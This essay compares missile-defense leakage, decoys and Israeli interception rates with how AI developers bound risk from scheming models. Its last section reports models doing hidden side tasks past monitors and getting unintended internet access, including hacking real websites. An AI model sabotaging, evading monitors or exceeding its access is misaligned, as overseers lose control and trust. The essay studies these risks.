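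A bad cost ratio matters less when the defender is much richer than the attacker. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, so the United States could outspend it at 15 to 1 for a long time. It could not have done so against the Soviet Union, the adversary Nitze had in mind. This is an argument for bounded defense, because a defender that plans only for a weak adversary can sustain a ratio that would be ruinous against a strong one. The ratio also leaves out the value of a city that an interceptor saves.

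Nitze's condition that a defense be able to survive attack has also shaped designs. Early plans for the Strategic Defense Initiative put ten interceptors on each satellite. Designers worried that the Soviets would shoot the satellites down, so they switched to Brilliant Pebbles, which would have placed each interceptor in orbit separately. The present system depends on a few large radars and satellites with little backup, and the American Physical Society panel judged it vulnerable to a direct attack on them.

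### Why a balloon can pass for a warhead

A warhead from North Korea would coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and the present system tries to hit it there. Because space has no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, a decoy such as a foil-coated balloon travels on the same path and at the same speed as a warhead weighing hundreds of kilograms until both reach the atmosphere, at an altitude of about 100 kilometers. Air resistance separates light decoys from the warhead only about 10 seconds before it explodes. A defense that waits for that separation can protect only a small area, such as a city or a military base.

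Before that point, the defender has to sort the objects by how they appear to radar and infrared sensors, and the attacker can alter how they appear to both. The attacker can make a decoy that resembles a warhead, but it is easier to hide the warhead inside a balloon and release it among empty balloons, perhaps with different shapes and coatings so that none stands out. The interceptor's own sensor offers little help because it detects the objects as points of light about a minute before impact and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

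Extra interceptors don't solve this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting the object it aims at. If four interceptors succeed or fail independently, there is about a 6 percent chance that all four miss. But if all four aim at an empty balloon, the warhead gets through every time. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single cause defeats several layers of defense at once.

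Three technical studies have reached similar conclusions about such countermeasures. In *Countermeasures* (2000), a group convened by the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT examined the full Clinton plan, including all its radars and satellites. The group analyzed three ways to defeat it: splitting a chemical or biological payload into many bomblets soon after launch, hiding a nuclear warhead among balloons, and wrapping the warhead in a cooled shroud so that the interceptor's infrared sensor would detect it too late. It concluded that any country able to build an ICBM could also build countermeasures that would defeat the system.

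In *Defending the United States* (2022), Steve Fetter and Jaganath Sankaran found that after two decades of work, the present system was still unproven and could not deal with simple, inexpensive countermeasures that North Korea could field. As another approach, they suggested using aircraft to shoot down North Korean missiles during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when the engines are still burning and no decoys have been released.

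The American Physical Society panel then considered attacks by one and by ten North Korean ICBMs, leaving out Russia, China and missiles with several warheads. Even so, it expected that over the next 15 years the present system would reliably protect against, at most, the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. It also found that Fetter and Sankaran's alternative, which suited the threat in 2022, was partly out of date a year later. In 2023 North Korea had tested a solid-fueled missile, the Hwasong-18, whose engines burn for about 170 seconds, compared with 289 seconds for its older Hwasong-15. Interceptors based on land, at sea or in the air would have little or no ability to defend the whole mainland against the new missile.

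The three studies are not independent, because Fetter took part in all of them, but their central finding has wider support. In 2011 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, stressed the importance of telling warheads from other objects in space. A 2012 National Academies report called that task the most formidable challenge for this kind of defense, but said better radars and interceptors could help.

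### The supporters' replies

Supporters of missile defense answer that real decoys are much harder to build than a description of balloons suggests. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* criticizes the literature for relying overwhelmingly on one 25-year-old assessment, and reviews what governments have built. The US Air Force began formal work on countermeasures in 1958, but by 1967 only one type of American missile, the Titan II, carried dedicated ones. In tests of another missile, chaff (clouds of reflective strips) did not fully hide the warhead. In a Soviet trial in 1961, operators of an experimental defense identified the inflatable decoys and intercepted the missile, according to the defense's chief designer. By 1978 the main American countermeasures program had cost the equivalent of $9.4 billion in 2024 dollars.

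This history weakens the claim that any country with an ICBM can easily add good decoys. North Korea's record is consistent with that history. In June 2024, it tested what it described as a missile with three warheads and a decoy, and the test probably failed.

That expense helps the defender less than it first appears, though. Much of the American money went to maneuvering warheads and to decoys that had to work inside the atmosphere, which is harder than fooling an interceptor in space. Even a $9.4 billion program could be worthwhile for the attacker. In the earlier example, ten balloons forced the defender to spend an extra $2.8 billion per missile, so four such missiles would cost the defender more than the program cost the attacker. According to CSIS, when decoys proved troublesome, the Air Force instead put several real warheads on each missile. It did so because an extra warhead, which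 the defender also has to hit, cost about as much as a good decoy and was more certain to get through.

Soofer (2024) made another reply in *First, we will defend the homeland*, a report for the Atlantic Council. He argued that a defense need not be leak-proof and that countermeasures that fool one layer may be useless against another. He proposed adding two existing weapons, the Navy's SM-3 and the Army's THAAD, behind the ground-based interceptors. His reasoning is sound if the layers fail for different reasons. But the SM-3, like the ground-based interceptors, hits its targets in space, so balloons that fool the first layer would fool it too. THAAD can reach into the atmosphere, where light decoys fall behind, but it protects a much smaller area. A layer that attacked missiles during their boost phase would avoid the decoys altogether, which explains much of the interest in putting interceptors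 in orbit.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a shield against missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The program, which became known as Golden Dome, had the broadest aim since Reagan's. In *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (May 2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system broadly consistent with the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

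Even that sum would buy only a limited defense. David Mosher, the CBO's director of national security analysis, said his team had sized the system for a relatively large North Korean attack or a "modest" Russian or Chinese one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs*. The order named every adversary, but the estimate does not cover a full attack by Russia or China.

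Most of the money would go to interceptors in space. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* puts their total at about $720 billion. That covers 7,800 satellites at $22 million each and nearly 1,600 replacements a year, since each satellite lasts only five years. The fleet could engage up to 10 ICBMs at once. It has to be so large because an interceptor must reach the missile within three to five minutes of launch, and at any moment most of the satellites are over other parts of the world.

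The fleet has to grow with the number of missiles an enemy can launch together. A defense against one solid-fueled North Korean missile would need at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit, and a defense against ten would need about 16,000, by the American Physical Society panel's figures. On the CBO's lower figures, the defender would pay $72 billion over 20 years for each missile in the salvo, more than 300 times the $210 million cost of a Sentinel missile.

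Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at CSIS, replied that the CBO had made several assumptions, including about the number and type of space interceptors. He added that the office admits it doesn't know what Golden Dome will cost, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Mosher accepts this, since the Pentagon has refused to brief his office on the design. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, has put its cost at $185 billion over 10 years, but his figure and the CBO's probably describe different systems.

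On September 17, 2026, Guetlein gave the first public details of what his program will do. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) quotes him as giving priority to "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing systems to meet these two threats, and the second, due by 2035, will rely on newer technology.

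The threat had not shrunk in the 20 months since the order. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and China is reportedly expanding its arsenal. Cost is a more likely reason for the narrower plan. Guetlein told lawmakers in the spring that space interceptors would not go into production unless the program could make them affordable, according to Defense One (2026). Without them, the CBO's estimate falls to $448 billion, but the system no longer meets the terms of the order. Guetlein has set priorities without abandoning the wider aim. The official bound still covers every adversary, but the work through 2028 covers much less.

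### How "limited" attacks grow

The narrower aim is also harder to meet than it used to be. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) lists the attacks that advocates of a smaller shield want it to stop. North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 ICBMs with several warheads each. A Russian submarine acting without orders could fire 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads in total. A limited strike by Russia or China, meant to coerce the United States, might involve a dozen missiles and 60 warheads. A single missile launched by accident could carry 5 to 10 warheads.

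Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego, who led the American Physical Society panel, are firm critics of Golden Dome. But they took these figures from Soofer, who wants to expand missile defense, so the two sides largely agree on the size of the problem. Soofer recommends a defense sized for about 100 Russian or Chinese warheads. At four interceptors per warhead, that would take 400 interceptors, nine times the number of ground-based interceptors in place today, not counting any fired at decoys.

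A single accidental launch, the smallest attack on the list, now involves at least as many warheads as the first stage of the Clinton plan was meant to stop. The North Korean attack involves as many missiles as the third stage was meant to stop, and more warheads. Both attacks have grown, though they are still described in the same terms.

Part of this growth may be a response to the defense itself. Lamb and Grego argue in a second article, *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026), that adversaries react to what a defense might become as well as to what it can do now, and that adding warheads is their simplest response. Soofer points out that American and Russian arsenals fell by about two-thirds after the United States left the ABM Treaty. This is good evidence that missile defense doesn't automatically cause an arms race, but it comes from a period when the American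 system had at most 44 interceptors and posed little threat to Russia's deterrent.

The word "limited" describes the attacker's situation (one submarine, one accident or one small country) but doesn't cap the number of warheads, which rises as each missile carries more. An AI developer would have the same problem if it defined its adversary as a single model acting alone, because each generation of models can do more alone.

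## What counts as success against an attacker who adapts

No country has fired an ICBM at the United States, so the best combat evidence on missile defense comes from Israel's two recent wars with Iran, in which American forces helped defend Israel. Iran fired 574 ballistic missiles at Israel in June 2025 and about 650 in the first ten weeks of the war that began on February 28, 2026. Israel reported intercepting 86 percent in the first war and 92 percent almost a month into the second. The 86 percent figure leaves out almost half of the missiles, and both rates are averages over periods in which Iran found ways to get more missiles through.

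### Counting the missiles of June 2025

Israel's defense ministry announced an interception rate of 86 percent on July 1, 2025, a week after the ceasefire. Binnie, in *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted*, described it as a share of all the missiles Iran launched. Later that month Cicurel (2025), in *Burn Rate*, estimated that the defenders had shot down 201 of 574 missiles, or 35 percent. Cicurel works for JINSA, a Washington think tank that promotes US-Israeli military cooperation. JINSA had counted the 574 missiles, along with 57 hits on populated areas. CNN's *US Used About a Quarter of its High-End Missile Interceptors* credited all 201 interceptions to the upper-tier systems, the American THAAD and Israel's Arrow-2 and Arrow-3, which hit missiles high in the atmosphere or above it.

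Both percentages can be right because Israel did not try to stop every missile. Some failed in flight, and commanders could save interceptors when a missile was heading for open ground. In JINSA's webinar *Defending Israel Against the Iranian Missile Threat*, Amikam Norkin, a former commander of the Israeli Air Force, put the rate at 80 to 83 percent or more of the missiles that Israel wanted to intercept. If the defenders had stopped 86 percent of everything Iran launched, they would have shot down 494 missiles, far more than JINSA ever estimated.

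The figure of 201 interceptions is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody counted them. Cicurel calculated it from two different counts of hits. Israel had reported 36 hits on populated areas. If those were the 14 percent of attempts that failed, the defenders had made about 258 attempts. Cicurel then subtracted 57 hits, a count JINSA had compiled from news reports and military statements, to get 201. Subtracting Israel's 36 instead would have given 222 and raised the success rate from 78 percent to 86 percent.

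In August, *Shielded by Fire* (Cicurel 2025) replaced this estimate with figures based partly on interviews with Israeli officials. Of the 574 missiles, 532 threatened Israeli territory. The defenders tried to intercept 322 of these and succeeded with 273. Of the other 49, 36 struck populated areas and 13 struck bases or infrastructure. These figures give a success rate between 48 and 91 percent, depending on how it is calculated.

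| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles intercepted, out of all launched | 273 of 574 | 48% |
| Missiles intercepted, out of those that threatened Israel | 273 of 532 | 51% |
| Missiles intercepted, out of those the defenders tried to stop | 273 of 322 | 85% |
| Missiles that missed populated areas, bases and infrastructure, out of all launched | 525 of 574 | 91% |

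The 85 percent rate comes closest to measuring how well the interceptors performed, but it probably omits cases where an interceptor missed and the Iranian missile then landed in a field, because the number of attempts exactly equals interceptions plus hits. The 91 percent rate better describes what Israelis experienced, though it is partly due to Iranian missiles that malfunctioned or landed in empty desert.

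*Shallow Ramparts* (2025), from the think tank FPRI, gives a broadly similar outside count of 50 to 60 identified impacts from about 500 missiles. Israeli officials claimed an interception rate of 90 to 95 percent during the war and 86 percent afterward, according to Israel Hayom's *Did Iran find a way to overcome Israel's missile shield* (2025).

### How Iran improved its odds

A larger share of Iran's missiles penetrated Israel's defenses as the war went on. The share rose from 8 percent in the first six days to 16 percent in the second half of the war, according to JINSA data in Ynetnews' *This is how Iran penetrated Israel's air defenses during the war*. CNN reported that it reached 25 percent on the last day. Iran's most successful attack came on June 22, when 10 of 27 missiles struck targets in Israel.

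The number of missiles that got through probably fell even as the share that got through doubled. *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* (Cicurel, 2026) gave daily figures that put 410 of the 574 launches in the first five days, which leaves at most 164 for the rest of the war. At JINSA's rates, about 33 missiles got through in those five days and no more than 26 after that. Israeli strikes had cut Iran's launchers from nearly 500 to roughly 100, so Iran could send only small waves.

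Iran also changed its tactics. From June 18 it attacked more often with fewer missiles at a time, used heavier and longer-range missiles, and fired from farther east, where Israeli aircraft had done less damage. It aimed less at military bases and more at cities. JINSA's count of 57 covers only hits on populated areas, so an attacker who switches from air bases to cities will score more hits on that measure even if the defense works as well as before. Mora Deitch, an analyst at Tel Aviv University's Institute for National Security Studies, also warned that the leakage figures do not separate failed interceptions from missiles that Israel let fall on open ground.

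Chance probably doesn't explain the attack of June 22, when 37 percent of the missiles got through, more than four times the rate of the first six days. If each missile had a 16 percent chance of getting through, only about one wave in 150 of that size would produce ten or more hits. A bounded guarantee would have to cover the June 22 attack too.

### Cluster warheads in 2026

Iran fired 73 missiles at Israel on the first day of the 2026 war and only 9 on the fifth. On March 6 Cicurel predicted that Iran could lose its ability to fire at Israel within a few days to a week. But in late March Iran was still firing about ten missiles a day, and it had changed the payloads of many of them.

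In the first two weeks, only 3 percent of the missiles fired at Israel hit populated areas. In *The Eroding Shield*, Cicurel (2026) reports that the average rose to roughly 27 percent from March 13 to 22 and attributes the rise largely to cluster warheads. Each warhead releases 24 to 80 small bombs that scatter over several miles. Israel's military assessed that more than half of the missiles Iran fired at Israel carried cluster warheads, compared with three known uses in June 2025.

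A cluster warhead releases dozens of small bombs partway down, each a separate target. Lappin (2026), in *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles*, reported that it releases them at an altitude of just under 10 kilometers and that Israel's lower-tier systems appeared to lose effectiveness after that. Arrow-2 and Arrow-3 therefore had to destroy the warhead before it opened. On March 19, Israeli officials reportedly acknowledged letting some of the small bombs fall to save interceptors, since each was less dangerous than a full-size warhead.

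At about the same time, Israel's military reported that it had intercepted 92 percent of more than 400 missiles, which is consistent with JINSA's 27 percent hit rate for March 13 to 22. At ten missiles a day, Iran fired about 100 missiles in that period, so about 27 hit. Of the roughly 300 earlier missiles, 3 percent, or 9, hit. That makes 36 hits from 400 missiles, or 9 percent, which leaves 91 percent intercepted. The average over the whole war stayed high despite a ninefold increase in the hit rate because Iran had fired most of its missiles before it improved.

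The military's spokesman also mentioned only four direct hits, apparently counting large warheads that arrived intact. Federico Borsari of the Centre for European Policy Analysis said in The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles* that by March 27 there had been nine hits by single warheads and 30 cases of cluster warheads. He called the Israeli data fragmentary and said a high-confidence assessment was difficult.

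The jump to 27 percent overstates how much worse the harm became. *Six key takeaways about Iran's missiles, two months into the war* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that at least 16 single warheads and roughly 50 cluster warheads had hit civilian targets by the tenth week. That is about 10 percent of 650 missiles, the same share as in JINSA's first count for 2025. The single warheads killed 14 people and the cluster warheads killed 10, so a hit by a cluster warhead was about a quarter as deadly as a hit by a single warhead. All but two of the 24 dead were outside bomb shelters. Iran's missiles killed at least 31 people in June 2025.

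Iran attacked more than a dozen countries in 2026, and its cheapest weapons did much of the damage. By late March it had fired about 1,560 ballistic missiles and 3,770 drones, and Cicurel put the overall interception rate above 90 percent. Drones accounted for more than 180 hits and ballistic missiles for more than 90. Drones were slightly less likely to hit than missiles (about 5 percent against 6 percent), but they cost only $50,000 to $70,000 each, and Iran could launch them from pickup trucks, which were much harder to find and destroy than missile launchers.

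### Shots that fail together

Defenders often fire more than one interceptor at a missile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single interceptor has an 80 percent chance of success. Two miss together 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time if they fail independently, so the pair succeeds 96 percent of the time. For n interceptors, each with a chance p of success, the general formula is:

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

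Now suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that the attacker has a countermeasure that defeats every interceptor alike. The formula becomes:

P(stop) = 0.95 × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

| Interceptors per missile | Independent failures | With a 5% chance of common-mode failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 76% |
| 2 | 96% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 99.84% | 94.8% |

If failures are independent, going from two interceptors to four cuts leakage from 4 percent to 0.16 percent. With the countermeasure, the two extra interceptors cut it only from 8.8 to 5.2 percent, and adding more cannot bring it below 5 percent. The defender would do better to spend the money on finding out whether the countermeasure exists and how to beat it.

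Combat records seldom show which column applies. On June 23, 2025, Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Two batteries of Patriots, a shorter-range American system, launched about 30 interceptors and stopped 13. If the crews fired two at each missile and the shots failed independently, each interceptor had about a 73 percent chance of success. But if the two shots in a pair tended to succeed or fail together, that chance could have been as high as 93 percent, and the second shot would have added little.

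The record of an earlier attack is just as ambiguous. In October 2024 Iran fired about 200 missiles at Israel, and the defenders launched about 30 interceptors to hit them in space. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* finds 15 fewer missiles in a Jordanian photographer's video than on Israeli radar. The defenders may have fired one interceptor at each target and destroyed half of them, or fired two at each and destroyed them all.

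Layers of different systems are supposed to avoid common-mode failure, but the cluster warheads show how an attacker can defeat several layers without beating each one separately. Suppose each of three layers stops 60 percent of what reaches it (invented numbers again). Together they let through 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent. If the warhead opens before it reaches the lower two, only the top layer can stop it, and leakage rises to 40 percent. Iran could therefore increase leakage without improving its missiles' chances against Arrow-3, the top layer.

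Different layers also share radars. Iran struck an early-warning radar in Qatar worth about $1.1 billion and a radar in Jordan of the type that guides THAAD. FPRI's *Over 5000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) warned that such damage lets more missiles get through or forces crews to fire more interceptors at each one. According to Breaking Defense, losing one radar may not be critical when only a few missiles are in the air, but losing even one or two could matter in a raid by dozens, like those in 2024 and 2025. Iran launched few large raids after the second day of the 2026 war, so it never fully tested the weakened network.

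Shelters are also part of the defense, and these failures affect them less. A concrete room protects people from a small bomb whether the interceptors missed, ran out or never had a clear target. But people still need a warning in time to reach it, and that warning comes partly from the same sensors.

### Fewer interceptors, more leaks

In June 2025 American forces fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s. Cicurel estimated that these were about 70 percent of all the interceptors used. The THAADs were roughly a quarter of the American stock. Israel has not published how many interceptors it fired. Arms Control Wonk identified at least 34 Arrow-3s and about nine Arrow-2s from videos. These counts are minimums because the photographer did not film every attack.

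The 2026 war used many more interceptors. In April CSIS estimated that the United States had fired at least 45 percent of its Patriot interceptors and between 53 and 80 percent of its THAADs, according to Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine. Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026) reported that the United States had also fired 130 to 250 of its 410 SM-3s, and that replacements take about five and a half years to arrive. In July CSIS raised its Patriot estimate to 65 percent, with fewer than 1,000 left, but put the drop in THAADs at only 38 percent, with 234 to 278 left, according to Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026).

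The THAAD figure probably improved because CSIS revised its estimate. New deliveries are unlikely to explain the change, since CSIS had projected that the United States would receive none between July 2023 and April 2027 (Breaking Defense, *No THAADs til 2027*, 2025). So even specialists know the size of this stock only roughly.

A defender short of interceptors lets more missiles through even before it runs out. Thomas Bergeson, a retired American general, told the JINSA webinar that crews who run low may go from two interceptors per target to one, and then fire only at missiles heading for something important. If each interceptor works 80 percent of the time, firing two at each of 100 missiles would use 200 interceptors and let 4 missiles through, while firing one at each would use 100 and let 20 through. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, warned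 that American stocks may already force commanders to take more risks of this kind.

A defender with more time can use fewer interceptors. A crew that fires once, checks the result, and fires again only after a miss would use an average of 120 interceptors against 100 missiles and still let only 4 through. This method works only if the missile is in the air long enough for a second shot. An Iranian missile takes 12 to 15 minutes to reach Israel but only 3 to 10 minutes to reach the Gulf states, so the Gulf states have less chance to save interceptors this way.

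Production limited the defense more than money did. Cicurel estimated that Iran's missiles cost between $1.1 billion and $6.6 billion in June 2025, and that the defense cost between $2.9 billion and $4.3 billion. The defense could therefore have cost from 0.4 to 3.9 times as much as the missiles, a cost-exchange ratio that Nitze wanted below 1. Israel's defense ministry estimated that the defense prevented $15 billion in property damage, so the interceptors were probably worth their price whatever the ratio was. But neither Israel nor the United States could buy more of them in time. In January 2026 the Pentagon agreed with the manufacturer to raise production of THAAD interceptors from 96 to 400 a year over seven years.

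In a long war, a bound on the threat therefore has to cover the total number of missiles as well as the size of each wave. Israel assessed that Iran still had about 1,000 medium-range missiles left after ten weeks. Iran could exceed such a bound by continuing to fire. Israel and the United States delayed this by destroying launchers and missiles on the ground, so the interception rates were achieved against an attacker whom their air forces were also weakening. In October 2024, Iran could still launch about 200 missiles in a coordinated raid. It sent about half of them at one air base, Nevatim, where the defenders stopped only about 65 percent, compared with 80 percent around Tel Aviv.

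### When one leak is too many

Israel could tolerate even the 32 missiles that got through at Nevatim. FPRI reported that they damaged no aircraft and only a handful of hangars. The defenders may have chosen not to try very hard to stop them, since an air base has a lot of open space. Each conventional warhead that gets through does limited harm, so a defender can let some through, add shelters, repair runways, and save interceptors for the missiles that matter most. The defender then succeeds by keeping the damage bearable for longer than the attacker can keep firing.

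A defense against nuclear warheads has to be judged by its chance of stopping all of them. If it stops each warhead with 96 percent probability, independently, it has a 44 percent chance (0.96^20) of stopping all 20 in an attack. At the 85 percent rate that Israel and its allies achieved against the missiles they engaged in June 2025, the chance would be about 4 percent. The defense succeeded in that war, but the same rate against 20 nuclear warheads would almost certainly have meant the loss of at least one city.

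Such a defense would still save many lives if the attack came anyway. At 96 percent, an average of 0.8 warheads would get through instead of 20. This is a good reason to build it as insurance, but a poor one for a government to take a risk it would otherwise avoid, such as striking first or refusing to negotiate, because that decision would expose the country to the 56 percent chance of losing at least one city.

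To have a 95 percent chance of stopping all 20 warheads, the defense would have to stop each with a probability of about 99.7 percent. On the earlier numbers, four independent interceptors per warhead, or 80 in total, would be enough. A common-mode failure invalidates this calculation, and its effect depends on how many warheads it covers at once. If a countermeasure has a 5 percent chance of working and works for all 20 warheads or none, the chance of stopping the whole attack cannot exceed 95 percent, and every warhead gets through in the other 5 percent of cases. If it has a separate 5 percent chance of working for each warhead, the chance of stopping the whole attack cannot exceed 36 percent, but it is almost impossible for all 20 to get through. In both cases, an average of one warhead gets through even with unlimited interceptors.

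A defender who cannot accept a single leak needs to know the chance that nothing gets through in an entire attack when the attacker uses the best possible tactic. So would an AI developer if a single success by a scheming model could be catastrophic. Experience rarely provides enough evidence that a defense meets so high a standard. To be 95 percent confident that a defense stops at least 99.7 percent of warheads, testers would need about 1,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure. Israel and the United States tried to intercept 322 missiles in June 2025, so even a perfect record in that war would have fallen well short of that number.

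## How AI developers decide what a model cannot do

A developer doesn't have to estimate leakage if it can show that a model lacks the ability to attack. A catastrophe requires certain abilities, and a model without them cannot cause it, whatever its goals. OpenAI long relied on this capability argument. It wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out its rules for handling dangerous abilities, that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. It also expected systems that could create severe risks to arrive soon.

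The capability argument is a bounded guarantee against every model below a capability threshold, whether the model is honest or scheming. The main difficulty is showing that a particular model is below the threshold.

### Three reasons to trust a model

A bank might leave a clerk alone with the vault because the clerk doesn't know the combination, because the clerk is honest, or because no money has ever gone missing. If the clerk is in fact a thief, only not knowing the combination would prevent a theft. The clean record is the weakest reason, since a thief waiting for a larger sum would also have one.

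AI developers likewise have to distinguish what a model cannot do from what it is not inclined to do and from what nobody has seen it do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds at some harmful task once in 1,000 attempts. It has about a 90 percent chance of never succeeding in 100 test runs, and the testers might conclude that it can't do the task. Over 10,000 attempts in real use, at least one success is almost certain. This calculation assumes that the model makes the same effort in the test as in real use.

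A developer can also fail to see what a model has already done. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, thezvi points out that the company's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that three of these cases involved hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. After investigating its models' behavior in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

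### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. Under the recent versions, the company considers a model acceptable to develop further and deploy if it reaches none of the listed capability levels, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set two levels for models that might undermine human control. In the September version, a model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, the company cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. For this level, the company suggested using an automated monitor to read the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the second level when the company cannot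 rule out the danger even with such monitoring. For that level, the company listed only "future work" as a remedy. It called both levels illustrative and did not tie either one to a decision about whether to accept the risk.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on April 17, 2026. This version merged misalignment with the risks of using AI for AI research and kept the first level almost word for word under a new name, Stealth and Situational Awareness. Once a model reaches that level, the company now periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from high-stakes internal use, and adds safeguards if it finds that risk unacceptable.

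The second level has no equivalent in version 3.1. The higher levels in the merged section concern whether a model has substantially accelerated AI progress and whether it could, at a similar cost, do the work of any Google team that improves AI. A model might learn to evade monitoring before it could replace a research team. The company could still notice this in its periodic assessments, but its framework no longer defines the point at which monitoring stops being enough.

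In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, welcomed the earlier warning but called the definition of the stealth level "notably vague". The reviewer could not tell which evaluations would decide whether a model had reached that level, and considered the level arguably the most important of the new ones to get right. The reviewer also noted that Google DeepMind does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when its teams disagree.

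Version 3.1 also changes the kind of argument the company can use. Below the stealth level, it can argue that a model is unable to undermine human control. Above that level, it may accept the risk because its safeguards are good enough or because the model is very unlikely to be inclined to undermine control. The company can therefore rely on a judgment about the model's inclinations once the model is capable enough to hide them.

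### Anthropic's four claims

Anthropic set out a more detailed argument in its Risk Report of February 2026, which focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. The report considered sabotage, in which a model uses its access to an organization's systems to make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic made four main claims.

| Claim | Kind of reason |
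|---|---|
| 1. Models trained by current methods are unlikely to pursue dangerous goals consistently | Training and experience with earlier models |
| 2. Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Observed behavior and some study of the model's internal workings |
| 3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Limited ability |
| 4. The model would find it very difficult to do ambitious harm under the existing safeguards | Limited ability |

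Claims 3 and 4 rest directly on the model's limited ability. Claim 2 also depends on it, because a clean assessment means little if the model could have deceived the assessors. Claim 1 has a condition about ability too. Anthropic inferred that Opus 4.6 was probably safe partly because people had used its predecessor widely without signs of hidden goals, but it said this reasoning works only if the predecessor is not dramatically less capable. A large jump in ability would therefore weaken all four claims.

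For Claim 3, Anthropic pointed out that the model still made careless mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and deleting files by accident. A model that slips up this often would struggle to keep a secret through many monitored conversations. Anthropic also told the model to complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its assigned work. The model succeeded 18 percent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning.

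An 18 percent success rate would be alarming if one success could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic answered that a catastrophe would take a series of subtle and difficult steps. If it took four independent steps, each as hard as the side task, the model would complete them all about 0.1 percent of the time (0.18^4). A later model that succeeded at each step 70 percent of the time would complete all four about 24 percent of the time. The need for several steps therefore gives strong protection against a weak model, but this protection shrinks quickly as the model improves.

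For Claim 4, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was poor at planning without visible reasoning and at carrying out long projects. It had less evidence on long projects than it wanted, because the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests. It relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought that, within three months, better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Even if those employees were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a staff in which up to 17 percent thought it could. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for stronger safeguards, but described a "gray zone" in which the distance to that threshold was unclear.

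Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had given a similar rating to its models of summer 2025. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the case for Opus 4.6 and agreed with the rating, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record does not show that the model is unable to cause one, and Anthropic did not have it when it released the model.

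### METR's objection to the research section

In a separate section of the February report, Anthropic considered whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, which might make progress too fast for society to manage. Anthropic rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe as very low. In May 2026 METR found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion.

METR objected most to the evidence from a survey of how staff used the model. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that a model could greatly accelerate AI research long before it could do all of it, a danger that a threshold set at full automation would miss.

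METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the evidence in its report was not enough to establish it.

The review also arrived late. Outsiders took about three months to check the February argument, and by then it no longer described Anthropic's most capable model. The company had already assessed a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated April 7. The abilities it examined included reasoning out of sight, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively.

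### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to thezvi, Anthropic's claims still added up to a "very low" risk, but it chose the higher rating because it was less certain of them. Anthropic did not conclude that its models had become able to cause a catastrophe. In the earlier formula, the change is closest to raising q, the chance that the real adversary lies outside the class, without changing e.

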